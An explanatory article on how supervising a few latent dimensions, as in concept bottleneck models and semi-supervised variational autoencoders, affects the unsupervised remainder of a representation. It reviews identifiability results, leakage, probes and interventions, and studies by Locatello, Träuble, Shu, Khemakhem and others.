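# How supervising a few latent dimensions changes the unsupervised rest of a representation

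## What it means to supervise part of a representation

A neural network turns each input into a vector of internal activations, its *representation*, and computes its output from that vector. Usually nobody decides in advance what each number in the vector stands for. Partial supervision sets the intended meaning of a few of them. During training, a loss term pushes these numbers to match properties that people have labeled, while the rest of the vector gets no labels. Researchers do this mostly to get networks that people can read and correct. For example, if one number stands for "bone spur", a radiologist can check it and change it if they disagree. Researchers still disagree about whether the labeled numbers end up meaning only what their labels mean, and about what happens to the numbers without labels.

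### A face autoencoder with ten numbers

An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an input into a short vector, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that vector. Training minimizes the difference between the input and the rebuilt copy. For example, an autoencoder for photographs of faces might compress each one into ten numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{10}$, each of which is a *latent dimension*. A latent dimension can also be a chosen direction in the ten-dimensional space, such as an equal mix of $z_3$ and $z_4$. A *concept* is a property of the input that people can name and label, such as smiling or wearing glasses.

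Suppose annotators have marked some of the photographs for smile and for glasses, and training pushes $z_1$ toward the smile label and $z_2$ toward the glasses label. Those two are the *supervised dimensions*, and the other eight are the *remainder*. Two yes-or-no answers are far too little information to reconstruct a face, so the remainder has to encode head pose, lighting, hair, age and whatever else the decoder needs. The labels don't determine which of the eight encodes pose, or whether any single one does.

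In *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014) built a larger version of this network, with seven units matched to labeled facial expressions and 793 free units. Only 4,178 of the roughly 102,000 face images had expression labels. After training, the free units encoded the person's identity, although the network had received no identity labels. Replacing the values of the expression units changed the expression in the decoded picture but left most of the face unchanged.

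### Attaching the labels

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts labeled concepts, then computes its final answer from those predictions alone. One network, $g$, maps the input $x$ to $k$ concept predictions $\hat c = g(x)$, and another, $f$, maps those to the answer $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name, though versions of it go back at least to 2009. Koh and colleagues tried it on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a grade of arthritis severity as the answer, and on bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing color as the concepts and one of 200 species as the answer.

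They compared three training modes, which differ in what $f$ is trained on and in whether errors on the final answer can change the learned concepts. Independent training fits $f$ on the true concept labels. Sequential training fits $g$, freezes it, and then fits $f$ on $g$'s predictions. Joint training fits both at once, minimizing the task loss plus a weight $\lambda$ times the concept loss.

| Training | Input to $f$ during training | Task loss changes $g$? | Bird error | X-ray error (RMSE) |
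|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true labels $c$ | no | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | predictions of a frozen $g$ | no | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | predictions of $g$ as it trains | yes | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard (no concept loss) | unlabeled activations | yes | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but it trains $f$ only on clean labels, while at test time $f$ receives noisy predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that sequential training removes this mismatch. Joint training did clearly better than both on birds. But it also lets $g$ adjust its concept scores to help predict the species, which is one way *leakage* can arise. Leakage is information in a concept's representation that its true label does not contain.

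Every unit in a strict concept bottleneck has a label, so the bottleneck has no unsupervised remainder. Designers add one when the concept set is *incomplete*, meaning that it lacks some of the information the task needs. This remainder, called a *side channel*, is a set of unsupervised dimensions that reach $f$ alongside the concept predictions. It can be much larger than the supervised part. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) examines a bird classifier with 22 concept units and 500 unsupervised ones.

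Semi-supervised variational autoencoders attach labels differently. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution for each input instead of a single point. Its loss has a reconstruction term and a term that pulls those distributions toward a fixed prior, normally a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every dimension. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) added a label variable $y$ next to the free latents $z$, so that the decoder rebuilds the image from both. If an image has a label, training uses that label as $y$. If it doesn't, training averages the loss over all possible labels, weighting each by the probability that the network's classifier gives it. With only these losses, the classifier would learn only from unlabeled images, so the paper added a classification loss on the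 labeled ones. On handwritten digits, $y$ held the digit and $z$ the writing style. Under the prior, $y$ and $z$ are independent, which encourages this split but doesn't guarantee it.

Auxiliary-loss training adds a term to the loss of an ordinary network. The term may come from a concept head, a small extra output layer that predicts the concept from a hidden layer. With a linear head, the supervised dimension is a direction in that hidden layer and need not align with any single unit. Koh and colleagues also trained such a network, and its 16.2% error on bird classification was the lowest of all their models. The added term can also be geometric. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a color autoencoder with four latent dimensions and a penalty that confines vibrant colors to two of them. This is a case of *anchoring*, which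 pulls labeled examples toward a direction or subspace fixed before training.

### The general objective

All of these methods combine the same ingredients. Write $S$ for the supervised dimensions ($z_1$ and $z_2$ in the face example) and $R$ for the remainder ($z_3$ to $z_{10}$). The objective is then

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in S} \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(z_j, c_j) \;+\; \gamma\, P(z_S, z_R).$$

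The task loss is reconstruction error for an autoencoder and prediction error for a classifier. The concept loss compares each supervised dimension with its label and is omitted for inputs without these labels. $P$ is any penalty on the remainder, and its weight $\gamma$ is zero in many methods. Independent and sequential training minimize the first two terms in separate stages.

The concept loss contains only $z_1$ and $z_2$, so its gradient with respect to the other eight dimensions is zero. Labels can still affect this remainder indirectly. Both parts share encoder weights, and once $z_1$ encodes the smile, the decoder can reconstruct it without the remainder. A penalty can also link the two parts. Much of the disagreement about partial supervision is about how strong these indirect effects are.

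In a variational autoencoder, $P$ is the pull toward the prior. Cheung and colleagues used a penalty aimed squarely at the split, half the sum of squared covariances between supervised and free units:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in R} \operatorname{cov}(z_i, z_j)^2.$$

This discourages the free units from rising and falling with the labeled ones, but it does not make the two independent. Suppose $z_3$ is 0 for every face without glasses, and $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, for faces with them. Its covariance with the glasses label is exactly zero, yet $z_3$ completely determines the label. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, states that zero correlation is enough for independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian, and that otherwise a method needs something stronger.

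### Where the idea came from

Reserving some latents for labels predates most current work on interpretability, and its original purpose was to improve classification. In 2007 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained autoencoders whose hidden layer also had to predict the class label. They called this partial supervision, but the label acted on the whole layer. The same year Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, split the layer. Their code for a handwritten digit had 50 numbers. A class objective applied to the first 30, and the other 20 were trained only for reconstruction. The code must include slant and stroke thickness for the decoder to redraw the digit, but these features interfere when a classifier compares codes by distance. The 20 unsupervised numbers gave the network a separate place to encode them.

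Snoek, Adams and Larochelle (2011), in *On Nonparametric Guidance for Learning Autoencoder Representations*, reserved blocks of hidden units for particular labels. In their experiment on photographs of toys, they tied 1,200 of the 2,400 hidden units to the toy's category. A simple classifier using only those units reached 94.02% accuracy, against 94.28% for the full layer. They tied the other 1,200 units to labels for lighting and camera angle, so the experiment is a stronger precedent for separating information into blocks than for leaving a block unsupervised.

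In *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning*, Valpola (2014) wanted labels to pick out what matters, so that unsupervised learning could then find more features of the same kind. This gives the unlabeled features a very different role from the one Salakhutdinov and Hinton gave their 20 spare units. If a few labeled faces show that an eye is a useful feature, unsupervised learning can use unlabeled photographs to find the nose, eyebrow and mouth, which tend to appear with it. The lower layers would keep details such as position and size and send them straight to the decoder through sideways connections. Valpola gave the face example as an illustration and reported no experiment on it.

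### Probes, bits and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen representation to test whether they can read a concept from it. They could test whether the remainder of the face autoencoder contains information about beards by collecting beard labels, training a probe on $z_3$ to $z_{10}$, and measuring its accuracy on new photographs. The result depends on the type of probe. For example, a logistic regression on the $z_3$ described above (0 without glasses, $\pm 1$ with them) would learn nothing about glasses, while a small nonlinear network would detect them perfectly.

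*Mutual information* removes the dependence on a particular probe, at least on paper. It measures how much knowing the representation $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the concept $C$:

$$I(Z;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid Z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If half the people in the photographs wear glasses, the glasses label carries one bit. If one in ten does, it carries about 0.47. Valpola notes that even a label with 1,000 possible classes carries less than 10 bits, several orders of magnitude below the content of a color photograph, which is a fair measure of how little the labels pin down. With high-dimensional continuous activations, researchers can only estimate mutual information, as Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges for the quantities that define leakage. A probe does supply a lower bound. If a balanced glasses label carries one bit and the probe's average log loss on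 new images is 0.2 bits, the representation holds at least 0.8 bits about glasses.

Neither measurement shows that the network uses the information. Imagine a layer with two activations, one tracking glasses and one tracking smile, and an output that copies the smile activation. A probe can read glasses from this layer without error, but changing the glasses activation will never alter the output. Something close to this happened in Salakhutdinov and Hinton's digit code. A nearest-neighbor classifier restricted to the 20 free units misread only 4.3% of digits, where guessing would misread about 90%, yet changing a single free unit did not change which digit the decoder drew. The 4.3% is a sign that a great deal of class information remained in the free units. It supports this reading at least as well as Salakhutdinov and Hinton's, who compared it with about 1% for their trained code and took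 it as a sign that class information sat mainly in the other 30 units.

Testing whether a network uses part of its representation takes an *intervention*, which means setting, removing or replacing that part and observing how the output changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted x-ray concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the network with a separate concept head, editing the head's output cannot affect the answer, because the answer is not computed from it. With a side channel, the free dimensions may carry the same concept and continue to affect the answer after someone has corrected the labeled dimension.

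The natural intervention in an autoencoder is to shift one latent and decode the result. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports that adding a constant to one latent channel moves the picture's color in a consistent direction, but only over a limited range, beyond which the spatial content changes too. A more drastic intervention, *ablation*, deletes a dimension by zeroing its incoming and outgoing weights.

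Interventions can also mislead, because they may feed the rest of the network values that it wasn't trained on. When all ten x-ray concepts were replaced with their true values, the independently trained model did best, presumably because its $f$ had been trained on true labels. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when given the correct concepts.

### Four views and the questions between them

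One view is that labels for smile and glasses leave the other eight dimensions undetermined, so many arrangements of them would satisfy the training objective equally well. A second is that a few labels also organize the unlabeled dimensions, which Ridgeway lists as "cross-over effects". A third is that the supervised dimensions themselves pick up hidden information, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) suggests that this happens in jointly trained bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga defends a fourth view, that an incomplete concept set makes some extra information necessary and that suitable training can make it harmless.

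These views can all be right about different networks, but they part on several questions that experiments can address:

- If two training runs use the same data and labels, does the remainder come out the same way?
- When related unlabeled concepts end up close together, did the labels put them there, or would the data have done so anyway?
- Does supervising one concept preserve information about the others or erase it?
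- Does the remainder hold a second copy of the supervised concept, and does the output depend on that copy?
- When a supervised dimension carries extra information, do interventions on it still work?
- Do answers from small image models hold for language models?

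## The view that labels on some dimensions leave the others undetermined

On the first view, if someone trains the face autoencoder twice from different random starting weights, $z_3$ might track head pose in one network and a blend of pose and lighting in the other. A latent dimension is *identifiable* if the data and the training objective determine it, up to harmless changes such as order, sign or scale. The case against identifiability starts with networks trained without labels.

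### Rotated latents fit equally well

In two dimensions, the usual Gaussian prior of a variational autoencoder is a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation about its center. If we rotate a trained network's latents with a rotation matrix $Q$ to get $z' = Qz$, and add the reverse rotation at the start of the decoder, the network produces exactly the same images. The new latents also fit the prior exactly as well as the old ones. But if $z_3$ was pose and $z_4$ was lighting, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with a sum and a difference of pose and lighting. The photographs alone give no reason to prefer either version.

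Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result. A representation is *disentangled* if separate dimensions track separate factors of variation, meaning properties such as pose that vary from input to input. Take any two or more latents whose prior density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

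$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Under such a map, changing any one of the old latents changes every new one. The theorem also covers uniform distributions, where a plain rotation would not work. Each such map gives a second generative model with the same distribution of pictures, so more data can't distinguish the two models. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one model is entangled with respect to the other.

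The theorem applies to arbitrary data sets and learning methods. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, so training might still reach the disentangled solution in practice. This would require an *inductive bias* (a built-in preference of the architecture or training procedure for some solutions over others) that suits the data.

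Locatello and colleagues tested how far such preferences go by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, each with ten latent dimensions. They combined six training objectives with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds on seven image data sets, and scored how well each network's dimensions matched the underlying factors of the images. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. This suggests that unlabeled dimensions are hard to interpret one at a time, although these networks had no labels at all. Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels on 0.01–0.5% of the data were enough for much better results on seven data sets.

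### How much freedom a label removes

A rotation in $d$ dimensions has one free angle for each pair of dimensions, or $d(d-1)/2$ in total. In ten dimensions, that is 45 angles. If labels fix three of the axes, only the other seven can rotate among themselves, which leaves $7 \times 6/2 = 21$ angles. The first label removes nine angles, the second eight and the third seven. The face autoencoder, with its two labels, has 28 free angles left, and removing all of the free angles would take nine labeled axes.

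The labels leave more than a rotation undetermined, since rotations are only the simplest maps that preserve a Gaussian. Twisting $z_3$ and $z_4$ by an angle that depends on their distance from the origin also leaves their distribution unchanged, but no single rotation can undo the twist.

How much this matters depends on what people use the unsupervised part for. Rotating it destroys no information, so a linear probe for beards can do exactly as well on the rotated dimensions as on the original ones by absorbing the rotation into its weights. But the rotation changes what a single coordinate represents, so shifting $z_3$ to turn a head, or ablating it to remove pose, could have a different result in each network. For rotations, at least, the claim is that the *axes* of the unsupervised part are arbitrary, though the information in it may be the same every time.

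### A conflict when factors correlate

A different difficulty arises when a labeled factor correlates with an unlabeled one, as factors outside synthetic data sets often do. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with body height and foot length. Suppose that height, $s$, has labels and foot length, $u$, has none. Suppose also that both have mean zero and unit variance, that their correlation is 0.6 (a value that keeps the arithmetic easy), and that the picture depends only on these two factors.

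Training forces dimension 1 to equal $s$. Dimension 2 can then be any mixture

$$z_2 = a\,u + b\,s, \qquad a \neq 0,$$

because the decoder can recover foot length as $u = (z_2 - b z_1)/a$. Every such mixture allows perfect reconstruction, so the height labels and the reconstruction loss together don't determine $a$ or $b$.

One natural choice is the faithful one, which sets $z_2$ to foot length, $z_2 = u$. Another is the decorrelated one, which subtracts the part of foot length that height predicts and rescales the result to unit variance, giving $z_2 = (u - 0.6s)/0.8$. Its correlation with height is zero, since the covariance of $u - 0.6s$ with $s$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Its correlation with foot length is $(1 - 0.36)/0.8 = 0.8$.

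| Dimension 2 | Correlation with foot length $u$ | Correlation with height $s$ | Variance of $s$ it predicts | Variance of $u$ it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ (faithful) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 36% | 100% |
| $1.19u - 0.42s$ (a compromise) | 0.94 | 0.30 | 9% | 89% |
| $(u - 0.6s)/0.8$ (decorrelated) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0% | 64% |

Suppose someone deletes dimension 1 to remove height from the network. With the faithful choice, the remaining dimension still predicts 36% of the variance in height. With the decorrelated choice it predicts none, but the deletion also removes 36% of the variance in foot length. Clean removal and a faithful unlabeled axis therefore conflict whenever the factors correlate. The compromise in the middle row sacrifices fairly little and may be the best option for some purposes, but no value of $a$ and $b$ achieves both goals. This conflict is separate from the problem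 of the remainder copying the height label, since foot length would predict height even in a network that had never received that label.

A penalty on the latents can determine which axis the model learns, but the common penalties favor a decorrelated axis over the faithful one. If height and foot length are jointly Gaussian, the decorrelated latents match the usual independent prior exactly. The faithful latents don't, and the mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.32 bits per picture. Cheung and colleagues' covariance penalty also favors the decorrelated latents. Träuble and colleagues proved a general form of this for models without labels. If the prior factorizes and the true factors do not, then under mild smoothness conditions a model can reach the optimal likelihood only if its latents are entangled. This result is stronger than Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because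 the disentangled solution is strictly worse here rather than one of many equally good ones.

### Experiments with correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on three data sets of simple images, resampled to vary how strongly a chosen pair of factors correlated. On Shapes3D, which shows a single object in a colored room, the main pair was object size and viewing angle. Their entanglement score was higher when two factors were harder to separate using the latents. They averaged it over 180 unsupervised networks per setting.

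| Correlation between size and angle (Shapes3D) | Entanglement of that pair | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was much smaller on the other two data sets. At the strongest correlation, the scores were 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16, so the size of the problem depends on the images and the factors. In the badly affected networks, one latent typically ran along the main line of the correlation and another ran across it. This fits an earlier result by Rolinek and colleagues, cited by Träuble and colleagues, that variational autoencoders tend to learn axes like those of principal component analysis, which picks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them. Training therefore favors some rotations over others, but when the factors are correlated, the favored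 rotation can be the wrong one.

Two remedies worked. In the first, Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled latents in a trained network and replaced them with a linear prediction of the two true factors. With 100 labels, the score at the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. But this procedure needs labels for both correlated factors, which partial supervision does not provide.

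The second remedy used pairs of images that differ in one factor, with no label identifying that factor. Networks trained on such pairs often reached a perfect disentanglement score, even at the strongest correlation. Someone who has labels for height but none for foot length may benefit more from such pairs than from additional height labels.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, analyzed how such constraints limit the alignment between latent dimensions and labels when every factor of interest has a label. They look for a linear transformation of the latents that maximizes the correlation between each dimension and its own covariate (an observed property such as a clinical variable). They compare four versions of the problem. The first puts no constraint on how the dimensions relate to each other, the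 second requires them to be uncorrelated, and the third interpolates between these two. The fourth, the exclusive version, requires each dimension to have zero correlation with every covariate except its own. They prove that total alignment is lowest in the exclusive version, higher in the uncorrelated version, higher still in the interpolated version, and highest in the unconstrained version.

Their formulas give the following values for two covariates with a correlation of 0.6, if the latents contain both covariates exactly:

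| Constraint | Correlation with own covariate | Correlation with the other covariate | Correlation between the two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Uncorrelated dimensions | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Halfway | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the second row, where both factors have labels, making the dimensions uncorrelated lowers each one's correlation with its factor by only 0.05. In the height example, where only height has a label and dimension 1 must equal it, the correlations are 1.00 for height and 0.80 for foot length, so the entire loss falls on foot length. In this example, labeling only one of two correlated factors makes decorrelation more harmful to the other.

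Łazęcka and Szczurek found the predicted ordering in simulations with ten latents, five of them tied to covariates, and 500 observations per run. It also held when they realigned image representations from three large pretrained networks, using 2,000 pictures with 20 animal classes as covariates. In gene and protein measurements from 150 breast cancer patients, with tumor subtype as the covariate, alignment and independence again traded off against each other. All these experiments concern the labeled dimensions. The method leaves the unlabeled latents untransformed, so it can't be used to choose axes for them.

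### What labels on a subset of factors guarantee

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties, and this distinction clarifies what a label achieves. In the face autoencoder, for example, $z_2$ is the glasses dimension.

- *Consistency*: if $z_2$ stays fixed while all the other dimensions change, the glasses in the decoded picture never change.
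- *Restrictiveness*: if $z_2$ changes while all the other dimensions stay fixed, nothing in the picture changes except the glasses.

A dimension disentangles its factor if it is both consistent and restrictive, and neither property implies the other. Both definitions extend to groups of dimensions, and one group is consistent exactly when the group of all other dimensions is restrictive.

Shu and colleagues proved that labels on a subset of factors guarantee consistency for that subset if the model exactly reproduces the joint distribution of pictures and labels and every factor is recoverable from the picture. Changes to the remaining latents can then alter only unlabeled factors, which helps people who want to edit pictures. The proof assumes exactly as many latents as factors, so it does not cover the spare dimensions that the unsupervised part of a real representation usually has.

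The same labels do not guarantee restrictiveness. The counterexample has one labeled factor, an angle, and two unlabeled factors that are uniform over a disk. For example, the data could be pictures of a colored dot on a round table, labeled with the dot's hue on the color wheel. A generator could draw the dot in the right hue but rotate its position around the table by the hue angle. Rotation leaves the uniform distribution over the disk unchanged, so the generated pictures and labels have exactly the right joint distribution. But changing the hue dimension from red to green also moves the dot around the table. The position coordinates in the remainder have no fixed meaning either, because the place they encode depends on the hue.

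Hue and position are independent in this example, so correlation does not cause the failure. The height example can also fail in this way. With the decorrelated choice, the decoder computes $u = 0.8 z_2 + 0.6 z_1$, so raising the height dimension by one unit lengthens the feet by 0.6. The faithful choice has both properties, but a probe can still predict 36% of the variance in height from the remainder. The remainder can therefore contain information about the label even when the representation is fully disentangled in this sense.

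Shu and colleagues measured consistency and restrictiveness in 864 generative networks trained on Shapes3D, most of them supervised on a single factor. The two properties were strongly correlated across networks, although the theory gives no reason for it. The researchers attribute the correlation to inductive bias and suggest that it misled earlier researchers, including Kingma and colleagues, into thinking that labels alone separate a factor from the rest. Among thousands of networks from Locatello and colleagues' study, they also found some with one property and not the other. They left open why the two usually occur together. Training on pairs of pictures that differ only in the labeled factor is a direct way to obtain restrictiveness.

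### When a label can identify the unlabeled dimensions

The best argument against this first view is that labels can carry information about unlabeled latents. In the colored-dot example, the dot's position had the same distribution for every hue. If it had varied with hue, for instance because red dots lay mostly near one edge, some of the rotations would have been detectable.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a theorem and a method, the identifiable variational autoencoder. They replace the fixed prior with one that depends on an additional observed variable $c$, such as a class label or a time index. The central condition is that the latents are independent of one another once $c$ is known:

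$$p(z \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid c).$$

The latents may correlate in the data as a whole, but only because $c$ affects several of them. Each $p(z_i \mid c)$ must also belong to an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. The map from latents to data must also be one-to-one.

The label must also take enough distinct values. If $m$ parameters of each latent's distribution vary with $c$, the theorem requires at least $nm + 1$ values, and their effects on the parameters must be linearly independent. For ten Gaussian latents whose means and variances both vary, $m$ is 2, so the label needs at least 21 values. Two yes-or-no labels, such as smile and glasses, give only four combinations, and four such labels give 16, so at least five are needed. A label for 200 bird species has enough values for up to 99 such latents.

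Under these conditions, unlimited data determine the latents up to a linear mixing of certain functions of them. Under somewhat stronger conditions, there is no mixing, and only the order of the latents and a separate rescaling of each one remain undetermined.

Whether a label reduces the ambiguity depends on how it changes the latents. Suppose two independent Gaussian latents have variance 1 under every label value, and the label changes only their means. Rotating them gives independent Gaussians with variance 1 and rotated means, so the label does not reduce the ambiguity. Suppose instead that the variances are 1 and 1 under one label value and 4 and 1 under another. A 45-degree rotation leaves the latents uncorrelated under the first value but gives them a covariance of size 1.5 under the second. This violates the independence condition, which rules out the rotation.

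Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on synthetic time series with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, using the segment number as the label. The average correlation between true and recovered latents was above 95%, while three variational autoencoders without the conditional prior failed to recover them. The data were generated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and 40 segments is far more than the 11 that five latents require. The published paper also claimed the result for discrete observations, but they found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

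These conditions fit some labels much better than others. A recording session or a hospital might shift the brightness of a scan, the age of the patients and the position of the body for otherwise unrelated reasons. A smile label fits poorly because age, hair color and beards remain related among smiling people, which breaks the independence condition. Lighting also probably has the same distribution whether or not someone smiles, and this theorem does not help determine a latent that the label does not affect.

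Partial supervision faces a further obstacle. The theorem assumes that the label influences the picture only through the latents and that one decoder serves all label values. If a supervised dimension equals a yes-or-no label, the decoder can recover the label from it and rotate the remaining dimensions differently for each value, much as the dot's position turned with its hue. Kingma and colleagues' digit model has this problem. Its prior also makes writing style independent of the digit, which removes the variation that could have identified the style dimensions.

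### What ordinary classification recovers

Training a classifier with cross-entropy, the standard loss, can determine more than the classes. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that the latents lie on a sphere, that each class $c$ forms a round cluster around a center $v_c$ with the same spread for every class, and that the map from latents to data is one-to-one. They prove that a network at the global minimum of the loss then recovers the latents up to a linear transformation.

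The reason is short enough to sketch. If all classes are equally common, the true log-odds between classes $c$ and $c'$ are linear in the latents:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \kappa\,\langle v_c - v_{c'},\, z\rangle,$$

where $\kappa$ measures how tight the clusters are. The classifier computes its own log-odds as a linear function of its last hidden layer, $h(x)$. At the optimum the two agree for every pair of classes. If there are enough classes, with centers spread over all directions, this is possible only if $h(x)$ is a linear transformation of $z$. By this argument ten latent dimensions need at least 11 classes.

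The classes don't have to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues first proved the result for a method that treats each training image as its own class, so the number and spread of the classes matter more than their names. In their experiments, networks trained on simple classification tasks recovered the latents up to a linear transformation, both in simulations and on a standard disentanglement benchmark. Linear decoders could also recover factors other than the training labels from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

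The assumptions could conceivably hold for the bird classifier, with its 200 species. Birds of one species are similar in color, size and beak, but a cluster that is equally tight in every direction would also require them to be similar in pose and background, which they aren't. The assumptions clearly fail for faces with two yes-or-no labels, because smiling people would have to be similar in age, lighting and everything else, and the labels have only four combinations, which is too few.

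Where the assumptions do hold, they weaken the first view without refuting it. A linear probe can then read every latent from the last layer, including unlabeled ones. But the linear transformation remains unknown because the clusters differ only in location, as with Gaussian latents whose means alone move. Labels for three concepts could fix three directions in a ten-dimensional layer, but the other seven could still rotate freely among themselves, leaving 21 angles undetermined.

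## The view that a few labels also organize the unlabeled concepts

Training can keep producing much the same arrangement of concepts even when the objective permits a huge number of them. People who hold the second view expect this to happen when a few concepts have labels. If a loss term fixes the place of red, orange should end up close to it and cyan far away, even though neither is labeled, because networks tend to give similar inputs similar activations.

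*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, by Sandy Fraser and Patryk Wielopolski, gives two further reasons. Related concepts tend to cluster in learned representations anyway, so a constraint on one of them can work with that tendency. Networks also lose plasticity early in training, which makes it easier to shape a representation from the start than to rearrange it later.

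Most of the evidence for this view comes from work on whether a few labels can disentangle a whole representation, and from work that fixes a single concept to a chosen direction and examines where the other concepts end up.

### A hundred labels per data set

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained about 52,000 networks on four sets of simple images: dSprites (flat shapes), Cars3D (rendered cars), SmallNORB (toys) and Shapes3D. Nearly all the networks were variational autoencoders with ten latent dimensions. The researchers used either 100 or 1,000 labeled images. A hundred labels cover between 0.01% (dSprites) and 0.5% (Cars3D) of the images in a set.

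They used the labels in two ways. For *selection*, they trained 36 networks without any labels, varying the random seed and the strength of regularization, and used the labeled images only to pick the best one. For *semi-supervised training*, they put 90% of the labeled images into an extra loss term and kept the other 10% for picking. The extra term is

$$R_s = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} \Big[\, c_i \log \sigma(z_i) + (1-c_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_i)\big) \Big],$$

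where $d$ is the number of factors, $c_i$ is the value of factor $i$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose $c_i$ is an object's size, and a fairly small object has $c_i = 0.25$. The term for that image is lowest when $\sigma(z_i) = 0.25$, which means $z_i \approx -1.1$. Each labeled factor therefore gets its own dimension, and that dimension has to rise steadily with the factor.

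With 100 accurate labels, semi-supervised training beat selection in 70.5% of comparisons. Each comparison used a randomly chosen data set and disentanglement score. The figure was 64.8% when the researchers reduced each label to at most five values, and 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. An encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than the methods that also used unlabeled images, so the unlabeled images helped considerably.

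Part of the benefit came from the order of the label values. When the researchers scrambled the order, so that a dimension had to jump around instead of rising with size, semi-supervised training usually did worse than selection. The disentanglement scores don't depend on order, so the labels had helped by giving the network information about which values are neighbors.

### Labels for two factors only

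In all of these runs, the labels covered every factor. The most relevant runs for the second view are those in which the researchers labeled only two randomly chosen factors, leaving one unlabeled in Cars3D, two in SmallNORB, three in dSprites and four in Shapes3D.

With two labeled factors, semi-supervised training won 50.0% of the comparisons with selection when 100 images were used and 62.6% when 1,000 were used. The breakdown by method is less favorable to semi-supervised training. The table covers the comparisons in which selection used the mutual information gap, one of the more reliable scores for this purpose. For each factor, this score is the difference in information between the two dimensions most informative about it, divided by the factor's entropy. The result is then averaged over factors. The four methods are variational autoencoders with different penalties for encouraging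 independent latents.

| Share of comparisons that training on the labels won | All factors, 100 labels | Two factors, 100 labels | All factors, 1,000 labels | Two factors, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 53.9% | 34.1% | 74.2% | 47.2% |
| FactorVAE | 64.5% | 46.4% | 75.2% | 63.7% |
| β-TCVAE | 58.5% | 37.0% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| DIP-VAE-I | 64.9% | 48.4% | 74.8% | 61.6% |

The standard deviation of these figures is 3 to 5 percentage points. With 100 images and two labeled factors, training on the labels did clearly worse than selection for two of the methods and about as well for the other two.

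Partial labels could still have been useful even with a figure near 50%, because selection used the same labels. Locatello and colleagues found that scores computed from two factors ranked the networks in much the same order as the full test scores, and concluded that missing factors do "not have a dramatic impact". But the networks in the selection runs were trained without labels, so the labels can't have organized anything in them and only helped to find the runs that had come out well.

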